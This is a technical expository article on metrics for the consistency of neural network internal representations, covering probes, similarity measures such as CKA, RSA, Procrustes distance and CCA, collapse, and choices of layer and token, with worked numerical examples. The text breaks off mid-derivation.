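# Coherence metrics for the internal representations of neural networks

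## What it means for internal representations to be consistent

A coherence metric scores whether a neural network's internal states agree with one another where, according to a stated claim, they should. Internal states are the lists of numbers that a network computes on its way from input to output. Researchers try to read information from these lists, such as whether a language model represents a statement as true, but the reading is of little use if it changes when somebody rewords the statement or trains the model for another week. There is no agreed standard metric, so anyone who wants to measure coherence has to build one, starting by defining "consistent".

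### States, probes and directions

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer then computes one list per token. The list for one token position at one layer is a vector of activations, called a representation or internal state.

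In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded states of this kind for yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave Google's language model Gemma 3 each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No", and recorded the state at the answer token. This gave them one state for the true answer and one for the false answer after each layer, regardless of which answer the model would have chosen.

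*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation matrix as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron of the layer. Each row is the layer's state for one input. With 500 questions and a layer of 4,000 neurons, the matrix has 500 rows and 4,000 columns. Nearly all measures of consistency start from one or two such matrices.

Which token the rows come from matters a good deal. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) tested whether the states of language models encode that a story contradicts itself. At the last token of the crucial sentence, a simple classifier distinguished contradictory stories from consistent ones with about 80% accuracy. At the last token of the whole story, its accuracy tended to drop sharply, especially for smaller models. The distinction may have faded, or it may have remained at the earlier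 position, where later computation could still access it. A metric that used only final tokens could not distinguish these two possibilities.

Such a classifier is called a probe, a small model trained to predict one property from internal states. Lampinen and colleagues used logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the state *h* by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, giving a score φ = *w*·*h* + *b*. The direction of the weight vector *w* is called a concept direction, here one for factuality. They fitted the probe on 90% of their general-knowledge questions and held back 10% for testing. They measured how well the direction works by the margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. If "No" scores 3 on the sound question and "Yes" scores −2, the margin is 5. If the two scores are swapped, the margin is −5, which means the probe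 scores the wrong answer higher than the correct one.

Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn a dictionary of directions, or features, without labelled questions. They rewrite each internal state as a sum of a few features, and researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this method assumes the meaning of an internal state stays fixed over a context. Using a single probe throughout a conversation relies on the same assumption, and coherence metrics are partly meant to check it.

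### Four claims

Calling a state consistent is incomplete, like calling a line parallel without saying what it is parallel to. We also have to specify what varies and what should stay the same as it does.

If a network's internal representations are consistent, questions that have the same meaning should produce states that lie close together, even when the wording differs. "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and "Is empty space able to carry a noise?" are one such pair. The representations are inconsistent if the states for these two questions are as far apart as the states for two unrelated questions.

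The context, meaning everything in the conversation before the question, can also change. A direction should keep the same meaning when it does. A probe that ranks "No" above "Yes" at the start of a chat and "Yes" above "No" forty messages later violates this requirement. Lampinen and colleagues observed reversals like this for questions on a conversation's own topic.

The network itself changes when training continues, or when someone trains a second copy from a different seed, which sets the random starting point of a run. Individual neurons need not match between two runs, but inputs that lie near each other in one run should usually do so in the other. If a question about sound lies near other physics questions in one run but near recipes in the other, the two runs represent it inconsistently.

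Representations of related beliefs should differ but fit together. For example, a network's states for "Sound travels through a vacuum" and its negation should yield credences that add up to one (probabilistic coherence). If a probe gives 80% for both, either the network's credences are incoherent or the probe is inaccurate.

Measuring consistency requires deciding which representations should stay the same and which should change. If a user sets a story in a universe where space is full of air, a state that drifts towards "Yes" on a related question may be tracking the story correctly. Lampinen and colleagues therefore used two sets of questions: general ones that no conversation should affect, and ones on the topic under discussion, where they expected change. A metric that combines the two sets counts ordinary adaptation as failure.

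### Outputs, accuracy and robustness

Most of the literature on consistency in language models is about what the models write. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviews this literature and covers only behaviour. The scores used in the literature are often very simple. For example, *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats one prompt *K* times and measures the share of repetitions that give the most common answer.

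Agreement between outputs does not establish that the states behind them are similar. Klabunde and colleagues, who compare pairs of networks, explain that two networks that behave alike may still have quite dissimilar states. If the networks behave differently, their states must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Likewise, a single model can answer "No" to both versions of the sound question from states that are far apart. This doesn't affect a user who reads only the answers, but it could affect someone who monitors the model by running a probe on its states, since a probe that works on one wording may not work on the other.

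Novikova and colleagues note that a model can be internally consistent and factually wrong. This would be true of a network that placed "Yes, sound crosses a vacuum" at the factual end of the direction for every wording and in every context. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out when an internal state should count as something like a belief, lists accuracy and coherence as separate requirements.

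Consistency is harder to separate from robustness. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, includes consistency metrics among its evaluation measures, defining them as measures of how stable outputs are under paraphrase and repeated sampling. A network is usually called robust if it keeps performing well when its input is disturbed, for instance by typing errors. Its internal states can change a lot as long as later layers are insensitive to the change. Even a very small change in a network's state can flip its answer if the original state was close to the boundary between "Yes" and "No".

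### The collapse problem

A network that maps every input to the same vector gets a perfect score on invariance, because neither rewording a question nor an hour of conversation changes its state. But the vector carries no information about the input.

Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, state the difficulty exactly. Write *I* ~ *I′* when one input is a permitted transformation of the other, such as a shifted copy of an image, and μ(*I*) for the state of input *I*. A representation is invariant if

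*I* ~ *I′* implies μ(*I*) = μ(*I′*).

A constant function satisfies this trivially, so they add a second requirement, selectivity:

μ(*I*) = μ(*I′*) implies *I* ~ *I′*.

Together, the conditions mean that two inputs share a state if and only if one is a transformation of the other. Applied to language, this means that two texts should share a state if and only if they have the same meaning. Every coherence metric must include some version of the requirement that texts with different meanings have different states.

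Real language models will not meet either condition exactly. A model that predicts the next word needs to keep track of wording as well as meaning, so two paraphrases will hardly ever have identical states, and a usable metric has to measure degrees of consistency. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) had already built a metric of this kind for image networks in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*. For each unit (artificial neuron), they found the inputs that excited it most. They then divided its local firing rate *L*, the share of transformed versions of those inputs on which it still fired, by its global firing rate *G*, the share of random inputs on which it fired. They set each unit's firing threshold so that *G* was 0.01 wherever possible. A unit that fires at the object that excites it most from every angle, and at one random image in a hundred, scores 1/0.01 = 100. A unit that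 always fires has *L* = 1 and *G* = 1, so it scores 1. Appropriately, networks in which every unit had learned essentially the same function tended to score very low.

Collapse also happens in practice, and designers of some networks have to guard against it. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) learn by predicting the internal state of one part of an input from the state of another part. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) explains that a constant state makes this prediction perfect, so the training loss falls to zero even though the state encodes nothing about the input. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) describes the usual remedies. VICReg adds terms to the training objective that keep the states varied and reduce redundancy between their dimensions. SIGReg, a newer method, pushes the distribution of states towards a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction.

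Partial collapse is probably the greater danger for a metric. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* defines it as the loss of variance along one or more directions, with the rest of the space intact. For example, a network might keep the topic of a sentence but lose the negation. Its states for two wordings of a question about sound would agree, and its states for sound and cheese would differ, so it would pass a test that checked only those two things. The failure would show up only when someone compared the states for "sound travels through a vacuum" and "sound does not travel through a vacuum" and found that they matched. The contrasting inputs should therefore be sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning.

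The simplest metric that covers both requirements divides the average distance between rewordings by the average distance between questions that differ in meaning. A value near 0 is good and a value near 1 is bad. If the representations collapse to a single point, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, so full collapse can't receive a good score. Similarly, a probe for beliefs that returns 50% for every claim carries no information, even though it satisfies the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to one.

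### What published work means by "coherence"

The word "coherence" alone does not identify what a paper measures. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* uses "coherence score" for agreement among repeated answers, and in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* coherence is a property of the story. Two other papers use the word for internal representations, but they mean quite different things by it.

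*Formalizing Consistency and Coherence of Representation Learning* (Strömfelt, Dickens and colleagues, 2022) uses an encoder to turn images into states, and decoders to read relations such as "is greater than" from pairs of states. The decoded beliefs are consistent if nearly all their probability falls on combinations of relations that obey a logical theory, here the rules of ordering. They are coherent if the same decoders produce consistent beliefs in two domains, in this case handwritten digits and pictures of block stacks.

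Calculating that probability in full is computationally demanding, so the experiments used a proxy, the average of −ln *p* over instances of the rules, where *p* is the probability that the instance holds. Consistency on the states of the digit images was only weakly correlated with how well the decoders carried over to the blocks, but consistency at points sampled from a Gaussian fitted to those states was, in most cases, strongly correlated with it. Testing only the available states can therefore mislead. The definition alone does not rule out collapse. An encoder that sent every digit to one point, with decoders that returned "equal" for every pair, would break none of the rules that Strömfelt and colleagues give as examples. Training on labelled relations discourages this collapse by penalising wrong answers.

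*Learning Coherent Representations* (Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "coherent" to features. A table of inputs by features is coherent if each feature is active on inputs that lie close together and each input activates features that lie close together. Every input must also have a feature that describes it well, and every feature must have an input that needs it. Sparsity, the principle behind sparse autoencoders, limits how many inputs a feature responds to but does not require those inputs to be close together.

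A training penalty based on the definition was tested on images of the digit 6 at 72 different angles. With this penalty, all features responded to a limited range of angles, compared with 63% under an ordinary sparsity penalty and 44% with neither. In a small language model, Claude Opus 4.7 judged an average of 87.6 of 256 features to be interpretable, compared with none in a version that only forced the features to be non-negative. When the training data included two digits, however, runs with some random seeds kept the digits apart, while others merged them into a single circle. Both outcomes meet the definition, so a representation can be coherent in this sense without being stable across training runs.

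Neither definition has become a standard. Novikova and colleagues found no commonly agreed definition of consistency in model behaviour and no standard way to assess it, and they call for research into its basis in representational spaces. A reported coherence score is hard to interpret without knowing what claim it is meant to support.

### The steps of a measurement

What can be standardised is the order of work. For the rephrasing claim and the sound question it goes like this.

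1. State the claim: what varies (the wording), what should stay the same (the state, or the probe's score) and what should differ (near misses such as "Can sound travel through water?").
2. Record the states. Fix the layer and the token position before looking at any results, and build one representation matrix for each set of wordings, with the questions in the same order.
3. Choose a measure that ignores only those differences between the matrices that do not matter for the claim.
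4. Find the chance level, for instance by shuffling the pairs so that each question is matched with a rewording of some other question. A similarity of 0.9 means nothing if shuffled pairs also reach 0.9.
5. Compute the result on the real pairs and report it next to the chance level, with its uncertainty.
6. Validate the metric on cases where the right answer is known independently. If people have sorted sentence pairs into same and different meanings, the score should separate the two groups, and a deliberately collapsed network should fail.

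## Similarity measures and what each one ignores

Swapping two neurons in a layer and rewiring the next layer to match doesn't change what the network computes, but it does swap two columns of the layer's representation matrix. Most people would want a similarity measure to ignore this. Deciding what else it may ignore is harder, because a measure that ignores too much can miss the inconsistency someone is looking for.

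Klabunde and colleagues survey more than thirty measures and describe what each one ignores using groups of transformations. Permutations reorder the neurons. Orthogonal transformations can also rotate or reflect the whole cloud of states, which preserves all distances and angles. Invertible linear transformations can stretch and shear the cloud as well. Isotropic scaling multiplies every state by the same positive number, and translation adds the same vector to every state. A measure is invariant to a group if applying any transformation in the group to either matrix leaves the score unchanged.

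Which differences a measure should ignore depends on its purpose. Klabunde and colleagues give a matrix and its negative as an intuitive example of two equivalent representations. Treating them as equivalent may be fine for comparing two networks, but a probe trained on one would fail badly on the other. The probe's constant *b* cancels out of the margin, so if every state changes sign, every margin does too.

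### Six measures

Let X and Y be representation matrices with *n* rows, where row *i* of each holds the state for the same question. The two matrices might come from two wordings of the questions or from two networks. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X.

The mean cosine compares each state directly with its partner:

mean cosine = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *x*ᵢ·*y*ᵢ / (‖*x*ᵢ‖ ‖*y*ᵢ‖)

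It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the length of each state. Rotating or translating one of the two sets changes it.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) never compares a state in X with a state in Y. Within each set, it takes the inner product of every pair of inputs, which gives two *n*-by-*n* tables, and then computes the cosine between the tables as if each were one long vector. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. For the linear version, with the mean of each column subtracted first, the formula is

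CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The CKA score lies between 0 and 1. CKA ignores orthogonal transformations because they preserve inner products, and translation because of the centring. It also ignores scaling, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) states that this holds for any nonzero scale factor, which includes −1.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, works with distances. It lists the distance between every pair of inputs in X, does the same for Y, and correlates the two lists:

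RSA(X, Y) = corr( *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), *d*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) ) over all pairs *i* < *j*

The choice of distance determines what RSA ignores. Euclidean distance makes it invariant to orthogonal transformations and translation. The original version used one minus the Pearson correlation between two states, which is not exactly rotation-invariant because it subtracts each state's average over neurons. RSA then compares the two sets of distances, usually with Spearman's correlation. Spearman's uses only the ranks of the distances, so RSA also ignores any change that preserves their order.

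Procrustes distance is what remains of the difference after the best rotation or reflection Q:

*d*(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √( ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\* )

Here ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A distance of zero means a perfect match. Unlike CKA, the distance depends on scale unless the user first normalises both matrices, and on position unless the user centres them.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) forgives the most. It looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for another such pair, uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. The score is the average of the correlations ρᵢ:

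CCA(X, Y) = (1/*p*) Σᵢ ρᵢ

where *p* is the width of the narrower matrix. Since the weights are free, CCA ignores every invertible linear transformation, and translation too.

The overlap of nearest neighbours compares only who is close to whom. If N(*i*) is the set of the *k* inputs nearest to input *i*, the score for that input is

|N_X(*i*) ∩ N_Y(*i*)| / |N_X(*i*) ∪ N_Y(*i*)|

and the overall score is the average over inputs. With cosine similarity as the criterion of nearness, it ignores orthogonal transformations and scaling. It also ignores everything that happens among inputs that are far apart.

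Klabunde and colleagues treat CCA and its variants as one family. Another family aligns the two sets before comparing them, and includes Procrustes distance and a version of the mean cosine that applies the best rotation first. CKA and RSA belong to a family that compares tables of similarities, and neighbour overlap belongs to the family of neighbourhood measures. The remaining families compare the topology of the two clouds, such as the number of holes, or summary statistics, such as the spread of the states. Summary statistics are of little use for coherence because they ignore the pairing of rows. For example, swapping the states for a question about sound and a question about cheese would not change the spread.

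### Four points by hand

Let X have the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and let a probe read the first coordinate, which we can imagine represents factuality. The probe scores a true statement 1 and a false one −1, and it gives 0 to two statements that differ only in some other respect. We compare X with a copy rotated by 90 degrees, a copy with every sign flipped, and a copy with the first column doubled.

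| | Rotated by 90° | −X | First column doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe scores (on X: 1, −1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, −1, 1 | −1, 1, 0, 0 | 2, −2, 0, 0 |
| Mean cosine | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overlap of 2 nearest neighbours (Euclidean) | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

If Y is the doubled copy, YᵀX is diagonal with entries 4 and 2, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 16 + 4 = 20. XᵀX and YᵀY are also diagonal. XᵀX has entries 2 and 2, so its norm is √8, and YᵀY has entries 8 and 2, so its norm is √68. CKA is therefore 20/√(8 × 68) ≈ 0.86.

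In the rotated copy, the probe no longer separates the true statement from the false one, but it does separate the two statements it used to score alike. In −X, its ordering is reversed. Doubling the first column keeps the order correct and widens the margin between true and false from 2 to 4. CKA, RSA, Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap all give a perfect score to the two changes that ruin the probe and a worse score to the one that leaves it working. CCA gives all three changes the same score, and only the mean cosine detects the damage.

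The RSA score of 0 comes from the choice of Euclidean distance. In X, both pairs of opposite points are 2 apart and the other four pairs are √2 apart. After the doubling, one opposite pair is 4 apart and the other is still 2 apart. These are now the largest and smallest distances, because the other four pairs are √5 apart. The rank correlation between the two lists of distances is exactly 0. With cosine distance, the two lists are identical and RSA is 1. Anyone who reports an RSA score should therefore name the distance.

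A large offset shared by all the states can hide their differences from the mean cosine. If we add (10, 10) to every state in both X and −X, the mean cosine rises from −1 to 0.995. Subtracting one common mean from both sets fixes this. Subtracting a separate mean from each would also erase any shift between them, which may be the thing to measure. In high dimensions, the cosine can also barely change when a coordinate that matters to a probe flips. If a probe reads one of 4,000 equally active coordinates and only that one changes sign, the cosine is 3,998/4,000 = 0.9995. A claim about a particular probe therefore needs the probe's margins reported next to the cosine.

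CKA can also miss changes that aren't rotations. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA resembles CCA with each direction weighted by how much variance it explains, so high-variance directions dominate the score. Suppose a matrix has one row per input and columns (10, −10, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), and the second column is replaced by an unrelated pattern of the same size, (0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71). CKA between the two matrices is 0.9999, while CCA, which weights both directions equally, is 0.5. A probe on the second coordinate could separate the last two inputs before the change, but gives them the same score afterward.

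### When to ignore a rotation

Ignoring rotations is useful when a measure compares different networks. *Convergent Learning* (2015) points out that swapping neurons gives many equivalent versions of any network, so there is no reason to expect two training runs to put the same feature in the same place. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the argument to rotations. Two networks can encode essentially the same geometry in different coordinates, and requiring individual units to match would exaggerate how much the networks differ.

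Why stop at rotations, when a following layer could undo any invertible linear map? Kornblith and colleagues object that training is itself sensitive to such maps. If the initial weights have no preferred direction, training on rotated activations gives the same distribution of training runs as before, but training on stretched ones does not. They also prove that a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same result for any full-rank representation with at least as many neurons as inputs. With 500 questions and 4,000 neurons, CCA would therefore return the same score whatever the states were. It needs far more inputs than neurons. (Other measures also drift upwards when inputs are few, a bias that belongs with the chance level.)

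Different networks share their axes to some extent. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that the axes of image networks aligned at above-chance levels across architectures and training data. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested twelve language models. They paired each unit of one model with the best-correlated unit of another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The average was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 when they randomly rotated one model's axes. The drop is small, but it occurred in all twelve pairs of models, and a rotation-invariant measure cannot detect it. Ignoring rotations still seems a sensible default for comparing separate training runs, although it misses a little real agreement.

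The argument for ignoring rotations doesn't apply within a single network. The states for two wordings of a question come from the same layer and share the same axes, and training has fitted the later layers to those axes. If rewording rotates the states, the next layer and any probe receive different inputs. A measure that ignores rotations would miss this change, which a test of coherence should detect.

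An unaligned measure, such as the mean cosine after common centring, is the safe choice for comparing representations across rephrasings or over the course of a conversation, along with the margins of a fixed probe. Separate training runs call for CKA, RSA or Procrustes distance. For two checkpoints of one training run, rotations matter only if people plan to keep using an old probe. If they will fit a new probe each time, even CCA may be right, provided that there are enough inputs and low-variance directions are as important as high-variance ones. Neighbour overlap suits systems that look up similar items by their internal states.

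Computing a distance both before and after alignment is often useful. In the four-point example, ‖X − Y‖ is 2.83 for the rotated copy and 4 for −X, and both fall to 0 after Procrustes alignment with the best rotation. For the doubled column, the distance is 1.41 both before and after. A large fall means that the states have moved together and kept their arrangement, so a refitted probe would probably work. If the distance hardly falls, the arrangement has changed.

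### Local and global agreement

A single score over all pairs of inputs can also miss fine distinctions such as negation. Most pairs in a varied set of questions are unrelated, so the score mainly reflects whether the representations separate broad topics, such as physics and cooking.

Neighbour overlap looks at the fine scale, and so does CKNNA, a variant of CKA that *RL's Razor* (2025) describes, which keeps only pairs of inputs that are mutual nearest neighbours in both sets. But a neighbour overlap of 0.3 and an RSA of 0.5 are on different scales, and one can't conclude from them that local agreement is weaker. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, put both on one scale with neighbourhood-weighted RSA. They rank all pairwise distances in each model once, which gives *u*ᵢⱼ for model A and *v*ᵢⱼ for model B, and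 then compute a weighted correlation of the ranks:

NW-RSA = Σ *W*ᵢⱼ *ũ*ᵢⱼ *ṽ*ᵢⱼ / √( Σ *W*ᵢⱼ *ũ*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *W*ᵢⱼ *ṽ*ᵢⱼ² )

where *ũ* and *ṽ* are the ranks minus their weighted means. In the simplest version, *W*ᵢⱼ is 1 if either input is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours in either model, and 0 otherwise. As *k* grows to include every input, the score becomes ordinary RSA.

Two toy cases, each with 20 points in five classes, show that representations can agree locally but not globally, and vice versa. In the first, both representations have the same geometry within each class but place the class centres differently. NW-RSA, which measures local agreement, is 1.00 for up to three neighbours, while global RSA is 0.14. In the second, the class centres agree but the points within each class are shuffled. NW-RSA at one neighbour is −0.16, while global RSA is 0.93.

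Real models look more like the second case. Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models, from BERT to Mistral-7B, on 10,000 web sentences at a time. NW-RSA was about 0.10 with the smallest neighbourhoods, which had 50 sentences, and reached about 0.31 with 2,000. Global RSA was about 0.53.

The 0.10 probably reflects more local agreement than it appears to, because the rule keeps pairs that are close in at least one model. If the two models were unrelated, a pair that is close in one would be at an arbitrary distance in the other, and the correlation over such pairs would be roughly −0.6, not 0. Wu and Khosla also tried weights that fall off smoothly and multiply across the two models, which should avoid this bias, and again found less local than global agreement. The gap seems real, but the two numbers alone aren't enough to determine its size.

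Wu and Khosla then defined "local" by meaning instead of distance. They used a language model to generate 150 groups of 50 related sentences for each of five kinds of relation, and computed RSA within each group. RSA was 0.48 across unrelated sentences, one from each group. Within groups, it was 0.50 for sentences with the same meaning, 0.52 for rewordings of one task, 0.46 for a shared discourse context, 0.44 for the same relation between different entities, and 0.33 for the same syntax with different words. So RSA did not collapse as it had among near neighbours. Sentences related in one of these ways need not be close together in a model's space.

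The 0.50 for sentences with the same meaning shows that a model's representation changes from one paraphrase to the next, and that these changes are partly similar across models. It is not evidence of invariance, because if a model mapped all paraphrases to one point, the distances between them would be only noise.

### Changing the input on purpose

Two models may agree closely because they represent the same meaning or just because they represent the same words. Wu and Khosla introduce counterfactual RSA to distinguish these cases. In model A, they measure the distance between the states for each pair of original sentences, *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ. In model B, they measure the distance from the state for *x*ᵢ to the state for an altered sentence *g*(*x*ⱼ), where *g* might swap subject and object. They then correlate the two sets of distances, leaving out the pairs in which *i* = *j*. If the score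 is well below the ordinary RSA score, the agreement depended on whatever *g* changed.

Changes to negation and logical scope, such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle" versus "A person is riding the bicycle", cut the score from 0.43 to 0.18. Turning "The president advised the doctor" into "The doctor advised the president", changing hierarchical syntax, and reversing the order of two sentences made almost no difference. Procrustes alignment and linear prediction, fitted on the original sentences and then held fixed, ranked the effects of these changes the same way. In a separate test, paraphrasing lowered RSA from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22.

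These models may still represent who advised whom, because counterfactual RSA ignores the distance between a sentence and its own altered version. The two sentences about the president and the doctor may have much the same relations to 749 other sentences and still lie some distance apart. The logical-scope result also has a weakness, since the altered sentences differ from the originals in wording as well as meaning. The gap grows through the middle layers, which Wu and Khosla take as a sign that more than vocabulary is involved, but they say their tests do not identify the cause.

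The comparisons so far are between models, and don't directly measure whether one model agrees with itself. But A and B in the formula can be the same model, which gives a useful coherence metric. It measures distances from original states to altered ones on shared axes, so it detects the sign flip that ordinary RSA ignores. In the four-point example, opposite points are the farthest apart within X, but the distance from a point in X to the flipped version of its opposite is 0. The correlation between the two lists of distances is −1, where ordinary RSA gives 1.

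### Scores for single inputs

An average over 500 questions can be high even when some questions score very low. If 450 questions have a cosine of 0.98 between wordings and 50 have a cosine of 0.2, the mean is 0.90. Someone monitoring a model would want to know which questions have the low scores.

The mean cosine is easy to split into scores for single inputs, since each input has its own term in the sum. CKA and RSA are harder to split because they only compare how each input relates to the others. Existing scores for single inputs, such as pointwise normalised kernel alignment, have the same problem, because an input's score depends on which other inputs are in the set.

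Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, get round it by bringing many models into one space. They pad the narrower matrices with zeros so that all have equal width and average them to get a template. They rotate each model's states to fit the template as closely as possible, average the rotated states to get a new template, and repeat until it settles. The final template is the barycentre. They then apply the learned rotations to inputs that played no part in the fitting, and score input *j* by the average cosine over all pairs of the *N* models:

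*S*ⱼ = 1/(*N*(*N* − 1)) Σ cos(*y′*ₚⱼ, *y′*_qⱼ) over all *p* ≠ *q*

where *y′*ₚⱼ is model *p*'s rotated state for input *j*. The score no longer depends on the other test inputs, although the rotations still depend on the inputs used to fit them.

Some inputs produce more agreement than others, and they are largely the same inputs whichever models are compared. Images on which convolutional networks disagreed also tended to produce disagreement among transformers. Agreement scores from untrained image networks were largely unrelated to those from trained ones, so the pattern isn't simply a property of the images. Among six-word sentences, language models agreed most on plain descriptions of everyday scenes and least on technical statements, fragments and scraps of web text. The best single predictor of agreement was how probable the sentence was as English, though the link was weak (a partial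 correlation of 0.19).

The same score can measure agreement between several wordings of a question within one network. The wordings take the place of the models and the rotation step is removed, so the score for question *j* is the average cosine between all pairs of its wordings. If the finding about probability applies within one model as well as between models, a stilted rewording could lower a question's score merely because it is unusual English, so the wordings should be about equally natural.

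## Recording the states and finding the chance level

The same model and the same 500 questions can produce quite different representation matrices, depending on which layers or tokens are recorded. Some choices make unrelated states look alike, and others hide real agreement. A score therefore means little without a description of the recording and a chance level.

### Layers, tokens and inputs

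The choice of layer should depend on the claim. If a probe monitors a model at layer 20, agreement at layer 30 is irrelevant to it. When no probe determines the layer, researchers tend to use a late one. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests similarity measures on cases with a known answer, uses the final hidden layer by default, and Wu and Khosla used the second-to-last layer for their main results. Using a late layer is slightly risky for claims about meaning, because the last layers prepare the model's next word. Two questions that both call for "No" may therefore end in similar states even if the model represented them quite differently in earlier layers. It is safer to record every layer and report the results for each.

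The last token's state is a good one to record because, in a model that processes text from left to right, only that state can draw on the whole text. But it also depends on what the last token is. If the original questions end in a question mark and the rewordings end in a full stop, the punctuation alone can increase the distance between their states. The answer token, which Lampinen and colleagues used, is the natural choice for a probe of truth. Its state depends on the answer as well as the question, so "Yes" states should be compared only with other "Yes" states.

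Wu and Khosla averaged the states of all tokens except special and padding ones. An average depends less on the final word, but it makes sentences that share words look more similar. If a token's state depended only on the word, and states for different words were orthogonal and equal in length, two sentences that each had ten different words and shared nine of them would have averages with a cosine of 0.9, even if the tenth word reversed the meaning. Real states also depend on context, so the effect is probably milder, but it makes it harder to separate sentences with similar wording and different meanings, which are the ones a coherence metric most needs to separate. The ReSi benchmark sensibly includes both the average and the state of the single token that feeds the classifier.

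Averaging also makes long inputs look more consistent than short ones. Suppose each token's state is a vector of length 1 that all texts share, plus independent noise of length 1. The states of two single tokens have a cosine of 0.5, while two averages over 20 tokens have a cosine of 0.95, because averaging shrinks the noise and leaves the shared vector unchanged. Rewordings should therefore be about as long as the originals.

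Question format can also inflate CKA and RSA. If half of the questions are multiple choice and half are yes/no, and every rewording keeps its question's format, both matrices will split into the same two clusters. The scores can then be high even if the states encode only the format. The remedy is to use one format throughout or to compute the chance level separately within each format.

The choice of inputs can affect a score more than the effect under study does. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested in fifteen languages whether trained speech models reproduce the acoustic layout of vowels better than plain spectral features do. The gap in RSA between the models and the spectral features was 0.0545. Changing which vowel categories they compared, while keeping the number of categories fixed, moved the gap by 0.146 on average. Going from five categories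 to twenty-eight moved it by only 0.005. If language models behave similarly, adding more questions to a set of physics questions won't show whether a coherence score holds for other subjects if the new questions are also about physics.

### Anisotropy and dominant directions

The states of a language model often point in roughly the same direction because they share a large common component, like the offset that raised the mean cosine between X and −X to 0.995. Researchers call this anisotropy. Suppose each state is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and a noise vector of length 1, and each noise vector is orthogonal to the shared vector and to all the other noise vectors. The inner product of two unrelated states is 3² = 9, and each has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10, so their cosine is 9/10 = 0.9. If we subtract the mean of all the states, which is very close to the shared vector,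 the cosine falls to about 0.

Suppose that half of the noise's squared length comes from the question's meaning, which two wordings of the question share. The raw cosine between the wordings is 9.5/10 = 0.95, only slightly above the 0.90 for unrelated questions. After centring, the cosine is 0.5 for the two wordings and 0 for unrelated questions. But the mean depends on the inputs, and centring on a set of physics questions removes whatever those questions have in common, so cosines from sets centred on different means aren't comparable.

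Some people also divide each column by its standard deviation, which stops a few very active neurons from dominating the score but also amplifies neurons that hardly respond to anything. Scaling each matrix separately can erase real differences. In the four-point example, it turns the copy with the doubled column back into X. Applying one matrix's scaling to both avoids this.

Centring removes only what all states share, and a few directions may still hold most of the remaining variance. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with brain recordings, estimates how many directions carry substantial variance with the participation ratio:

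γ = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the *i*-th principal component, and the principal components are the directions of greatest variance, in order. If one component has variance 100 and another 99 have variance 1 each, γ is only 3.9, although the states have 100 dimensions. To test whether a few dominant directions account for an RSA score, *Language, Not Code Abstraction* removes the leading components and recomputes RSA.

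The same check would have revealed the earlier failure of CKA, which stayed at 0.9999 when an unrelated pattern replaced a low-variance column. Without the leading component, CKA is 0. But a dominant direction may also carry the meaning, so it is best to report the score with and without it.

### Why unrelated states get a high CKA

Even after centring, CKA is not zero for unrelated states. Suppose X and Y are *n* × *d* matrices whose entries are all independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The numerator of CKA, ‖YᵀX‖², is the sum of the squares of the *d*² entries of YᵀX. Each entry is a sum of *n* products of independent numbers, so its square averages *n*, and the numerator is about *nd*².

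In the denominator, XᵀX has *d* diagonal entries, whose squares average *n*² + 2*n*, and *d*(*d* − 1) other entries, whose squares average *n*. These add up to *dn*(*n* + *d* + 1), and YᵀY gives the same total. Therefore

CKA ≈ *nd*² / (*dn*(*n* + *d* + 1)) = *d*/(*n* + *d* + 1)

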